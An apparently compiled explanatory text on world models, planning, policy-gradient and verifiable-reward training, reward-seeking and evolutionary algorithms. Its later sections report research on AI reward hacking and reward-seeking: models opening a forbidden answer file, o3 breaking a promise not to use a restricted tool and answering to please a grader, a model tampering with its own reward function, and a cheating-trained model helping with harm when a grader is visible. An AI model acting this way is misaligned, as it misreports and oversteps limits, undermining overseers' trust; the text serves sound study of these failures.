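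In MuZero, the prior directs the search to promising moves and also keeps it among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Giving a program more time weakens the prior's influence, so extra time helps less reliably with a learned model than with exact rules.

These tests are harder than MuZero's normal use. With its value network, MuZero played substantially better with search than without it in all three environments. In Go, it kept up with AlphaZero when both searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. But a strong prior guided the Go searches, so they don't show that the model could evaluate unusual moves.

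### Dreamer

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its model to train a policy instead of searching at each move. The third version, DreamerV3, repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays and stores what it sees, does and receives.
2. The world model learns to compress each observation into a state and to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. It also learns to reconstruct the observation, so the state has to keep most of what is on the screen.
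3. Starting from stored moments, the model generates imagined sequences of about 15 steps in which the policy chooses the actions.
4. A value function learns to predict the return in these sequences, and the policy learns to choose actions that increase it.

When Dreamer acts, its policy picks an action immediately, and its model only tracks the current state. This makes Dreamer fast, but unlike MuZero, it can't use more computation in a difficult situation. Rewards more than 15 steps away influence the policy only through the value function.

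Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, and it did so within 100 million steps of play. A player has to gather wood, make tools, and mine stone and iron before reaching diamonds, so random actions almost never produce one. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025.

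*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. Its world model, which has two billion parameters, learned from recordings of people playing. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model. It used about a hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent from OpenAI. In the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%.

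The diamond rate is low, but the agent could not correct its model by trying things out. Learning without trial and error would matter for a robot that can't practise safely. The model's accuracy also matters more in this setting, because an agent could learn to rely on the model's mistakes. Earlier Minecraft models sometimes changed the item in the player's hand or showed structures the player had never built.

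### Giving the goal as an image

MuZero and Dreamer need rewards during training. Other agents learn a model from recorded observations and actions alone, and their objective is an image of the desired result, given to them when it is time to act. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) places V-JEPA 2, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel in this group. All three turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predict how actions will change it, so they don't need to predict pixels.

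LeWorldModel is a small example that trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder, which turns each frame into an embedding z of 192 numbers, together with a predictor, which estimates the next embedding ẑ from the current one and an action. The loss has two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the prediction error. Minimizing it alone can produce a useless encoder, because giving every image the same embedding makes prediction perfect. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the embeddings to spread out in a bell curve in every direction. DINO-WM avoids the problem by using an encoder that another project has already trained. MuZero's reward and value targets give it some protection, since identical hidden states can't predict different rewards or values.

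To act, LeWorldModel encodes the goal image as z_goal and looks for actions that minimise

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

where ẑ_H is the predicted embedding after H steps. The planner uses the cross-entropy method. It tries many random action sequences in the model, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats. The agent carries out the first few actions of the final plan, looks at the result and plans again.

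A common test is Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM on Push-T, and it planned up to 48 times faster, in under a second. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, and clearly better at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the room images vary too little to match the bell curve that SIGReg requires.

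V-JEPA 2, released by Meta in 2025, applies the approach to real robots. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and the part that predicts the effects of actions learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Its planner also minimises the distance between a predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal image. With this method, robot arms picked up and placed objects in two labs that had supplied no training data.

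These agents can change goals without retraining, but their objective depends on the encoder. Decoded images of LeWorldModel's predictions show the right overall scene but lose details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. If the goal image differs from the present only in that angle, the objective may measure too small a difference for the planner to act on. The objective and the model can therefore share a fault, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a mistake.

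The cost C also ignores everything before the end of the plan. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026), in *ACID*, object that it doesn't account for whether the robot could really carry out the imagined movement. They check imagined movements using inverse dynamics, which means working out what action connects two successive states. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) instead averages the distance to the goal over the whole plan, which worked far better in its tests than using only the distance at the end. That average could be a poor choice when the agent has to move away from the goal first, for example to get around a wall.

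Even a model that predicts well can fail to get an agent to a distant goal. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel for Super Mario Bros. and trained it on 737,134 frames from 32 levels. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines on episodes it hadn't seen. When given an image of a nearby goal, the planner brought Mario to within two and five pixels of the target. When given a single image of a distant goal, it couldn't reliably get him past the first major obstacle.

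One likely reason is that similarity to the goal image doesn't measure progress. If the goal is many screens away, a jump over the next pipe may not bring the current embedding any closer to the goal's. A value function would help by estimating how much work remains, but the agent must learn that too, possibly from much more varied data.

### Language models as world models

Software environments mostly respond in text, so a language model can serve as their world model. It reads the commands and outputs so far, along with a proposed command, and predicts the next output. Qwen-AgentWorld, from Alibaba's Qwen team (June 2026), is a language model built for this purpose.

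An agent can practise inside such a model, as Dreamer does, without waiting for real programs to run or risking damage to them. It can also predict the results of several commands and run only the one with the best predicted result. Before deleting a folder, for example, an agent could check whether the model predicts that a later step will fail because a file is missing.

A language model can learn to predict the error message that follows a mistyped command, but it can't know the contents of a file it has never seen and may make up plausible ones. A coding agent can often get exact results by running its program in an isolated copy of the system, as AlphaProof does by using Lean. A learned model is therefore most useful when real runs are slow, expensive or hard to undo.

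### Errors that grow with depth

A learned model's mistakes build up over a long plan because each prediction starts from the one before. If every step has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, a 5-step plan avoids them 95% of the time, a 25-step plan 78% and a 150-step plan 22%. In practice, one mistake makes others more likely, because the model then predicts from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data.

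In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly planning gets worse as goals get farther away. They gave agents images of Push-T goals that were 25, 50 or 75 steps away, or chosen at random. The table gives success rates for DINO-WM and two systems that plan at two levels, HWM and the researchers' own ID-WM.

| System | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | Random goal |
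|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| HWM | 96% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| ID-WM | 90% | 60% | 50% | 26% |

DINO-WM's success rate falls much more steeply with the number of steps than it would if the model had an independent 84% chance of getting through each stretch of 25 steps. In that case, it would reach 71% of the goals at 50 steps and 59% at 75.

ID-WM shortens the chain of predictions. Its upper level proposes five subgoals, each up to 25 steps from the last. The lower level, which in this test is DINO-WM, then finds the actions that lead from one subgoal to the next. Each level makes only five predictions in a row, because one lower-level prediction covers five steps of the game. A single-level planner would need 25 to look as far ahead.

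A longer plan is also harder to search, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. To separate this difficulty from prediction error, Zhou and colleagues let a single-level planner replan three times as often, which gave it about as much computing time as ID-WM. On a version of Push-T without images, its success rate rose only from 21% to 28%, while ID-WM reached 77%. They concluded that prediction errors were the problem. The result is reasonable evidence for that but not conclusive, since each round of the search still tried only 300 sequences, which may be too few for a long plan.

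Even with two-level planning, ID-WM fails on three quarters of the random goals when it works from images. It also takes indirect routes, because it scores a plan only by how far from the goal the plan ends. In a medium-sized maze, it needed 164 steps on average when it succeeded, compared with 34 for HIQL, an agent with a learned value function. But HIQL reached only 2% of the random goals in the version of Push-T where ID-WM reached 77%.

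### Exploiting the model's mistakes

Planning and training can also select for the model's mistakes, so a small average error can become a large error in the chosen plan. Suppose a language world model wrongly predicts that 5% of broken programs will pass their tests. If an agent considers 50 broken programs and the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that the model predicts a pass for at least one, and the agent will then choose a program with a predicted pass.

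In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent with three parts. A vision network compressed each frame, a memory network predicted the next compressed frame, and a very small controller chose the action. They first tested the agent on a car-racing game, training the controller in the real game. The agent scored 632 with the vision network alone and 906 when the controller could also use the memory network's internal state, above the 900 needed to solve the task.

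They then trained a controller entirely inside the learned model of a scene from the shooting game Doom, selecting controllers with an evolutionary algorithm. Monsters throw fireballs at the agent, and the score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 counts as solving the task. In the learned game, some controllers found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these tricks did not work in the real game.

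The remedy was to make the learned game less predictable. The memory network gives probabilities for what comes next, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the program samples from them. The table gives average survival times for controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
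| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the limit in the learned game, but in the real game it scored slightly below random actions, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller solved the task. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), explains that the extra randomness makes it harder for the controller to exploit the model's flaws. Too much randomness also hurts performance, and the score in the learned game doesn't show which temperature is best, so the builder has to find it by testing in the real game.

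*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The case resembles that of the racing agent that circled for checkpoint rewards, except that here the objective, staying alive, was right and the model was wrong about which actions would achieve it.

Planners that search at run time have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues describe how a powerful search finds "wormholes", impossible shortcuts that exist only in the model. ID-WM's upper level generates each subgoal from a list of random numbers, and the planner searches for numbers that lead towards the goal. Extreme numbers can produce impossible subgoals, so the planner penalizes numbers outside the range from −2 to 2, which contains about 95% of the values in a standard bell curve. The penalty consistently raised the success rate.

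Another remedy is to gather more real experience. When DreamerV3's policy learns to exploit an error in the world model, the agent tries the same behavior in the real environment and fails, and that failure becomes training data for the model. Dreamer 4 can't correct its model this way because it learns only from recordings.

A builder can check whether the planner is exploiting the model's errors by carrying out two sets of plans in the real environment, one chosen by the planner and one at random, and comparing the results with the model's predictions. If errors only build up with depth, the predictions for both sets should get less accurate as the plans get longer. If the planner is exploiting the model, its plans will fall short of their predicted scores by much more than the random ones.

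## Training a policy on reward without a planner

An agent can learn to act well without predicting what its actions lead to. In model-free learning, it tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so that the actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the current state and outputs a probability for each action. After training, the agent needs only one pass through the network to choose an action. Much recent training of language models works this way.

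### The policy gradient

Training should raise the expected return, J, by changing the network's parameters, θ. Without a model, the agent can't calculate what a different action would have led to. It can, however, estimate the effect of a small change in θ from episodes it plays with its current policy. For a task without discounting, the formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in θ that raises a quantity fastest. At each step t, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and Gₜ is the return from that step onwards. The agent plays some episodes, multiplies each direction by its Gₜ, averages the results and changes θ slightly in the resulting direction.

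The formula needs no model of the environment. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions taken and the environment's probabilities for what happened next. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on θ, so their gradient is zero.

A policy with a single parameter shows how an update works. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, the first paying 1 and the second 0, and takes the first with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). Here θ is the first action's logit. At θ = 0, both actions have probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.5 for the first action and −p = −0.5 for the second, so the average is

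0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25

A step of size 1 raises θ to 0.25 and the first action's probability to about 0.56. After ten such updates, the probability is 0.87.

Real agents must estimate this average from a limited number of tries. With one try, the agent in the example either takes the first action and raises θ by 0.5, or takes the second, earns no reward and leaves θ unchanged. These updates are right on average but noisy. Methods usually reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, which here is 0.5. Taking the first action then changes θ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and taking the second changes it by (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so either try gives the correct update. Many methods train a value function to use as the baseline, and the agent doesn't need it after training.

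Reward appears only in the update. After ten updates, the finished policy is the formula for p with θ = 1.91, which doesn't record the reward for either action. Rewards of 101 and 100 would have produced the same average updates and the same policy.

### Rewriting the objective after training

Suppose the designer now swaps the two actions' rewards, so that only the second earns any. An agent that plans with the new objective switches on its next choice. The trained policy keeps taking the first action 87% of the time until someone trains it again. Even with exact gradients, the second action becomes more likely than the first only after 11 more updates. If earlier training had pushed the first action's probability to 99.9%, the agent would try the second only once in a thousand choices, so it might take a long time to detect that the rewards had changed.

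The blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses two tic-tac-toe players that make the same move in every position. One works out its moves from the rules, while the other looks them up in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first player can adapt at once, but someone has to rewrite the other's table. The post compares this difference to psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowing what actions lead to, and habits, which a situation triggers more or less automatically. To test for habits, psychologists can make a food unpleasant after a rat has learned to press a lever for it, and heavily trained rats often keep pressing.

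A commenter on the post objected that AlphaZero's network seems fairly goal-directed even without its search. The network chooses good moves in positions that were not in its training data, and a trained network may do some planning internally. So a policy can pursue its old goal skilfully in new situations and still fail to respond when the designer changes the objective.

If the builder reversed AlphaZero's objective by changing only the rules code, so that the program should try to lose, its play with search would change partly. The new objective would have little effect until a simulation reached checkmate, as in the earlier example where the builder changed the score for a draw.

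It helps to reverse the sign of the network's values too, but the network's move probabilities still come from the old objective. In the earlier six-simulation example, the pawn move becomes the best and the bishop move the worst when the signs are reversed, but the knight move still has the highest prior probability.

| How the program chooses | Original objective | Reversed objective |
|---|---|---|
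| Network's most probable move | Knight | Knight |
| Search with 6 simulations | Bishop | Knight |
| Search with 800 simulations | Bishop | Pawn |

The short search avoids the bishop move but visits the knight move most, because the knight move has a high prior. The long search spends about 88% of its visits on the pawn move. In a real game, even the reversed values would be only approximate, because the network learned its values from games in which both sides tried to win.

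MuZero is harder to change because its learned networks predict the rewards, so the builder has no separate scoring rule to edit. Dreamer's policy also needs retraining, but this can happen inside the existing model if the builder can supply new rewards for the imagined states.

### Language models and checked answers

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. It first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then train it on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A typical version repeats four steps:

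1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, usually reasoning at length before each one.
2. A program checks the answers, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer.
4. It makes every token in the above-average answers more likely, and every token in the below-average answers less likely.

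If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers count for +0.75 each and the wrong ones for −0.25 each. If all eight are wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on the model already getting some answers right.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied training on reward in a game where using a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When switches made up 1 in 23 of the decisions in the text the models first learned from, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of answers learned to switch, even though most rewarded games involved the key. Training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were too rare in that text, training strengthened the preference for the key instead.

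In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This can happen because updating the network for one situation changes parameters it also uses in others. Reward can therefore strengthen a general way of choosing as well as the specific actions that were rewarded.

Training can also narrow what a model does. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites earlier findings that training can raise the success rate on a single try while lowering the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to 0% on the second. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 20% to 45%. But its average chance of solving a problem at least once in ten tries falls from 89% to 50%,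 because it almost always solves the first problem and never solves the second.

A checker that sees only the final answer gives the same reward however the model reached it. Harry Booth's article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which the startup Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. After ordinary training, the models opened it almost every time. Goodfire's alternative uses signals from inside the network to penalise cheating. The company says this sharply reduces the problem, though it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

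During training, the objective is the checker's score, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In ordinary use, nothing scores the answer. The user's request describes a goal, but it affects the answer only as part of the trained policy's input text.

Some systems keep using a checker after training. A coding agent might write ten programs, run tests on them and submit the one that passes the most. This adds a simple planner whose objective is the test score. Changing the tests can immediately change which program the agent submits, but it can only choose from the ten that the policy wrote.

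### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts their example of a squirrel hiding nuts. The squirrel needs to see, move, remember and deal with other squirrels, all of which help it avoid hunger. On this view, a designer doesn't need a separate objective for each ability, because an agent that pursues one reward in a rich environment will need them all.

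AlphaZero is good evidence for this. Its reward depends only on the result of the game, yet its network came to represent material, king safety and threats. Bowling and colleagues separate the question of what reward can produce from the question of whether every goal can be written as a reward. AlphaZero is evidence only about the first, and someone could accept either claim without the other.

*Scalar reward is not enough* objects to using a single number as the reward and recommends giving an agent a list of rewards, one for each objective. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that maximising reward neither explains what we observe of intelligence nor provides a useful framework for studying it. The squirrel example is weak here because almost any useful ability could help an animal get food. It is therefore easy to credit an ability to reward afterwards, but much harder to predict which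 abilities will develop.

The word "enough" also leaves out much of what successful training needs. AlphaZero needed exact rules and an evenly matched opponent, and AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems. When every answer to a problem fails, the model can't learn anything from a reward for success. The hypothesis may still be true given a rich enough environment and a good enough learning method, but then much of the success comes from those conditions.

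### Does the trained agent pursue reward?

Even if reward can produce every ability, a trained agent may not care about reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward mainly strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The essay argues that training doesn't produce such agents by default.

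Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Each reward triggers an update that strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the trash, such as recognising it and picking it up. Later the robot may work out that pressing the button would trigger an update. But it has never received a reward for wanting the button pressed, so it may have no reason to press it.

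The policy gradient supports part of Turner's argument, because reward is a multiplier in the update and the finished policy contains no reward term. Turner's essay is mainly about model-free methods like this one, but Turner does expect AIXI to maximise reward, because Hutter defined it to do so.

Turner argues that training for high reward favours anything that always goes together with reward. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours aiming at reward. Turner is answering the objection that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, and a policy that aims at reward should do well.

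A second objection is that a network trained with a model-free method, which has no planner, can still learn to plan internally, and it might plan for reward. This makes it unsafe to infer an agent's goals from the name of its training method, but it doesn't show which goal the agent will learn.

Language models raise a third problem, because their training data discusses reward before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike the robot, a language model may therefore start with thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner has accepted this point and has come to consider reward optimisation more likely since 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. As a test, Turner asks whether a model would reliably choose more reward over completing the task, and would try to influence the reward signal itself. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers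 tried to lead a model step by step from flattery to changing its own reward function, which it did in well under 1% of trials.

The study of people and animals raises a similar puzzle, because one quantity may not be able to fill both roles of reward. Slides by de Font Reaulx point out that reward is expected to be both a simple, innate signal for learning and the thing an agent is trying to achieve.

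### When the agent learns another goal

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues gave an early demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in the platform game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which they always placed at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they later moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still got past obstacles competently, so its skill had carried over to the new levels, but it no longer pursued the goal it had been rewarded for.

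The reward was correct, but during training "collect the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same rewards, so the updates did not favor either goal. A planner with the game's exact rules and the same reward would have gone for the coin. Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, since the two goals then sometimes led to different rewards.

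The CoinRun results support Turner's view that an agent can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward. They are weaker evidence about whether agents ever pursue reward itself, because a small game-playing network has little chance of learning what a reward process is. A language model, by contrast, can have detailed beliefs about the program that grades its answers.

### Measuring reward-seeking

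*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards affect what the model does. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring. A model can hack from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering the grader.

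Ordinary tests can't separate a reward-seeker from a model that aims to do what its developers intend, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing Python loops and users preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used its grader's preferred style more often than the second copy used that style, the difference measured how far the model favoured the grader's preferences over the users'.

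Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains why the documents had to describe two opposing parties. When early experiments described only one party's preference, models often assumed that everyone else shared it. A model trying to please users might then adopt the grader's preferred style because it believed users liked it too. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. To check the method, they trained one model to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

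They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to any authority.

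Another test, this one of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the model couldn't complete its task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
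|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In log-odds, which the researchers use for their coding comparisons because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, it grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The later version's honesty depended more than the earlier version's on what it thought would earn a reward. When its documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the earlier version. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises after reading them than before.

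This is strong evidence that beliefs about reward can influence a trained policy, and that their influence can grow during reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. The results also come from particular coding tasks and from models without safety training, so we can't infer from them how often released models behave this way.

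One example comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray information in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, so it answered 4. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such answers are.

The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for environments that are easier to exploit and those that are harder to exploit. When Anthropic altered the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward in training. So its behaviour depended on this information, at least in those environments.

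### Why reward-seeking might spread

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait itself doesn't help. Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention a grader, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the others. Mentioning a grader then has a positive covariance with reward, 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.016, so training will tend to make it more common. This can happen even if the model just tends to mention a grader on problems it would have solved anyway, unless training compares only answers to the same problem.

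*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether traits spread when they accompany rewarded actions. It used the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates changes in a trait to its covariance with success. A simplified experiment linked a trait to the quality of an action and varied both the strength of the link and how common the trait was. Traits became more common when they were associated with higher reward and less common when they were associated with lower reward, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait couldn't spread if no action showed it.

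Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its aim is to let developers address the pressure that spreads a bad trait.

*Physics of RL* suggests that greater variety in training is one pressure that makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in many environments, while a narrow habit may work in only one.

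A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a habit that works in one environment starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and each rewarded episode multiplies the weight of the strategy it reinforces by 1.01. Over 1,000 episodes in a single environment, the habit and reward-seeking are reinforced equally, so the habit stays 1,000 times as likely. If the episodes are instead split evenly among ten environments, and a different such habit works in each, then each habit is reinforced in 100 episodes and reward-seeking in all 1,000. Reward-seeking ends up nearly eight times as likely as any one habit.

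In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate. Models like this assume that reward-seeking works across environments and that the habits it competes with don't. If honest effort to solve the task also works everywhere, variety may favour it just as much. The rise in o3's reward-seeking fits the hypothesis, but the experiment compared stages of one run, so it can't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

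Training could favour other motives for the same reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting reward in the current episode is only one of several such motives, and that the others carry different risks. A low score on a test for reward-seeking wouldn't rule out the others.

The behavior a model learns from graded tasks may also be limited to situations that involve grading. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed automatically graded tasks they could find. The model often cheated on such tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that involved neither hacking nor grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, though the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making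 a grader clearly visible. Tests of a policy trained on checked answers should therefore run the same task with and without signs of a grader.

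## Selecting candidates by fitness

An evolutionary algorithm tests a set of complete candidates, gives each one a score called its fitness, and makes new candidates from those that scored well. It ignores single actions, whereas reinforcement learning changes a policy according to the actions it took. A candidate can be anything a program can copy, alter and score, such as the weights of a neural network, the design of a lens or a piece of code. Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary algorithm to find their Doom controllers.

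### One generation at a time

Most evolutionary algorithms repeat the same cycle:

1. Start with a population of candidates, often random ones.
2. Run each candidate and compute its fitness. For a walking robot, this might be the distance it covers before it falls.
3. Select parents, giving fitter candidates a better chance.
4. Make new candidates from the parents. Mutation changes a copy of one parent slightly at random, and crossover combines parts of two parents.
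5. Replace some or all of the old population with the new candidates, and return to step 2.

In step 3, the designer has to decide how much a candidate's lead in fitness should raise its chance of becoming the next parent. Suppose four candidates have fitness 1, 2, 3 and 14. The table gives each one's chance under some common methods.

| Selection method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to fitness | 5% | 10% | 15% | 70% |
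| The same, after adding 100 to every score | 24% | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| In proportion to rank | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Tournament: the better of two random draws | 6% | 19% | 31% | 44% |
| Truncation: the top half only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Selection in proportion to fitness takes into account how much better one candidate scores than another, which makes sense if the scores have a natural zero and a meaningful scale. But one very high score can fill the population with near copies, and adding a large constant to every score makes selection almost random. The method also can't handle negative scores. Selection by rank or tournament avoids these problems. A tournament needs only comparisons, and drawing more candidates makes selection stricter. Truncation is simple and fast, but it quickly removes variety that might have been useful later.

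Chance in the draws also affects which candidates become parents. If four parents are drawn independently, a candidate with a 70% chance on each draw fills all four places 24% of the time. Stochastic universal sampling spaces the draws evenly, so this candidate always gets two or three places.

Small mutations keep most of what already works, while large ones can reach more distant solutions but usually make the candidate worse. Crossover helps if the parents' good features work independently of each other, which is often untrue of neural network weights. In step 5, many algorithms copy the best candidate unchanged so that the best score can't fall. If the scores are partly random, that candidate may just have been lucky, so the algorithm should test it again.

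### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy (ES), in the form now common for neural networks, keeps one current candidate and scatters a population around it at random. It then moves the current candidate in the direction

g = average of f(μ + σε) · ε / σ

Here f is the fitness function, μ is the current parameters, and σ sets the size of the random changes. Each ε is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, drawn from a standard normal distribution.

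Suppose there is a single parameter x and f(x) = −(x − 3)², so fitness is highest at x = 3. The search starts at μ = 0 with σ = 1, and the two samples of ε are +1 and −1. Their fitness is −4 and −16, so

g = [(−4)(1) + (−16)(−1)] / 2 = 6

This is the true gradient of f at 0. A step of 0.1 × 6 moves μ to 0.6 and raises its fitness from −9 to −5.76. The algorithm needed only values of f, so it would work even if f came from a simulator that nobody could differentiate.

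Either sample alone would be misleading. The sample +1 gives −4, which would move μ away from 3, and the sample −1 gives 16. Using opposite samples cancels the fitness they have in common, much as a baseline does for policy gradients. Other random pairs would give different estimates, but those estimates would still average 6.

When f isn't a parabola, g estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of f, which is the average fitness of candidates scattered around μ. ES therefore favours parameters whose neighbours also do well. Suppose fitness is 10 on a spike of width 0.1, 5 on a plateau of width 4, and 0 elsewhere. With σ = 1, candidates centred on the spike average 0.4 and those centred on the plateau average 4.8, so ES favours the plateau even though the best candidate is on the spike.

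*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train networks for simulated robots and Atari games. The method's main advantage was its speed when run on many computers. Computers that share their random seeds can each reconstruct every ε, so they only need to exchange fitness scores. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on one 18-core machine.

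Evolution strategies (ES) usually needed more experience than reinforcement learning. With about three times as much experience, ES did better than A3C, a policy-gradient method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and worse on the other 28. The total computation was similar because ES doesn't train a value function or pass gradients back through the network. On six robot tasks, ES needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much experience as TRPO, another policy-gradient method, to reach the same performance.

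### Is fitness the same as reward?

Fitness and reward can be the same number. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), which evolves programs that land a simulated spacecraft, defines a program's fitness as its total reward averaged over several episodes. Both turn the designer's goal into a number that training raises, and a mistake in that number does similar harm in either case. For example, an evolutionary algorithm whose fitness function rewarded checkpoints would also favour the racing agent that circles to collect them.

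But training uses the two numbers differently. A policy gradient can credit each action with only the rewards that came after it, and a value function can narrow that credit further. Fitness is one score for the whole candidate, so if it is an undiscounted total, moving a reward from the first step of an episode to the last leaves it unchanged.

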